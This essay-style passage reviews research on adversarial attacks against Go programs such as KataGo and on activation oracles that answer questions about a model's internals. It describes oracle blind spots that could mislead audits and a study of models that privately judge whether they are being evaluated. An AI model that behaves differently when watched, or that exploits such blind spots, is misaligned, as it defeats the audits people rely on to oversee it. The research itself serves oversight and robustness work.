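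Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better rule. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. Wang and colleagues found support for it by changing the colour of one stone in a real position. This broke the ring but left the best next moves the same and changed the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu found the same error in three other Go programs.

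KataGo forecast a win and also played as if the ring were safe, so it probably had not represented the right answer. This differs from the failure that Christiano and colleagues describe, in which a human simulator gives a wrong answer although the network has represented the right one. KataGo's mistake is more like confusing the number of ships with their total area, because the rule it learned was nearly always right in training.

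### How later defences fared

Searching further ahead reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. In December 2022, Wu changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings. By May 2023, a retrained version that used search won all 400 test games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of its games.

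Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions. They also tried a stronger defence, in which KataGo and its opponent took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. Opponents with further training against each version still found rings that it misjudged:

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, with more practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
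| May 2024, with further practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The opponents and the amounts of search differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the opponents it had trained against. The new opponents used rings of other sizes or with different stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues thought people would find these differences subtle, and said they made the rings no harder to defend against. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general category, even though its labels were correct.

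The researchers also tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other affected programs used convolutional layers, so they trained a Go player with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this player remained vulnerable to the original attack, and according to Scientific American, a new opponent beat it in 78% of games. This weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, though he had said a transformer might do no better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions it misjudges.

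Wu says in Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Average accuracy may be enough for a question head if nothing is searching for its mistakes. But a planner that chooses actions by their predicted answers, as Berg and colleagues' robot does, also searches for mistakes, even if nobody intends it to. It can choose a bad plan over a good one if the network wrongly predicts the desired answers for the bad plan.

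### Language models that answer questions about activations

A question head for a game usually reports a fixed list of features, but researchers have begun training language models to answer a much wider range of questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* calls this task LatentQA. The name comes from 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, who used examples with known answers to train a language model for the task.

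*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains oracles, which are copies of a model with a small set of trainable weights added. Researchers insert an activation from the original model into the oracle's first layer and ask a question in words. According to the paper, earlier systems of this kind learned narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believed about its user, and researchers tested them on new examples of the same task. The paper trains its oracles on a more varied mix of questions and tests them on tasks very different from those in training.

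An oracle can fail by giving answers that nobody can test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The evaluators thought that training oracles to express appropriate confidence would help. The paper also mentions sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This reduces invented answers, but a human simulator would also give consistent answers.

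Extra training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports this in oracles trained further on the activations of models trained for a word-guessing game, in which the researchers know the hidden word. Blind spots are dangerous in an audit, because people may take an oracle's failure to find something as evidence that the thing isn't there.

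An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is under evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle might favour whichever came last. They also took activations from three depths of the model. An answer about a model's beliefs is harder to check than a count of ships, which can be compared with the screen.

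Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained their answers from experiments on the network instead of human judgement. They trained models on three kinds of question:

- what information a feature inside the model encodes;
- how the model's internal activations affect one another;
- how particular words in the input influence the output.

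Existing interpretability techniques supplied the correct answers. With tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions to a degree that Li and colleagues call "non-trivial". A model usually learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This is encouraging for a question head that shares a trunk with the policy, because that head also has direct access to the computation it reports on.

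Questions about what influences an output come closer to testing causal faithfulness than questions about what is on a screen. Their labels can also cover facts that a person couldn't see by looking at the input. But the techniques that produce these labels can be wrong, and an explainer could learn to predict what a technique would report, including its mistakes, just as a human simulator learns to predict what a person would say.

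### Which kinds of transfer researchers have shown

Several systems answer correctly on new inputs similar to those in training, and Das and colleagues' decoder even worked on unfamiliar combinations of colour and object. KataGo's forecasts, however, can be badly wrong when an input looks ordinary to people but violates an assumption the network relies on.

The evidence of transfer to new questions is mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues showed transfer only to new questions of the three kinds used in training. *Activation Oracles* tested tasks very different from those in training, but about half of the oracle's answers may be too generic to check, so it is hard to judge how far they can be trusted. There is less evidence of transfer to new networks. Researchers have used oracles on modified copies of the models the oracles came from, but this is a much easier test than using them on a separately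 trained network. In Go, mistakes carried over between networks. Wang and colleagues' opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, though even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

None of this work shows that answers stay true for facts that no labeller could check. Nobody can test that directly, because scoring the test requires the right answers. The closest substitute is to test facts that the researchers know but the labellers don't, and the cloaked ships would work well for this. Researchers could train a network to predict future frames, and train a question head on counts made by human labellers with cloaking switched off. They would then switch cloaking on and compare the head's answers with the game's memory.

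They would also need to train a probe on the game's memory to find out whether the trunk represents cloaked ships. If the probe finds four ships and the head answers "three", the head has learned to report what people see. If both give "four", the head has learned to report more than its labellers could see, at least for this fact in this game. The researchers should repeat the test with trunks from several training runs, since the way a trunk stores cloaked ships could determine the result.
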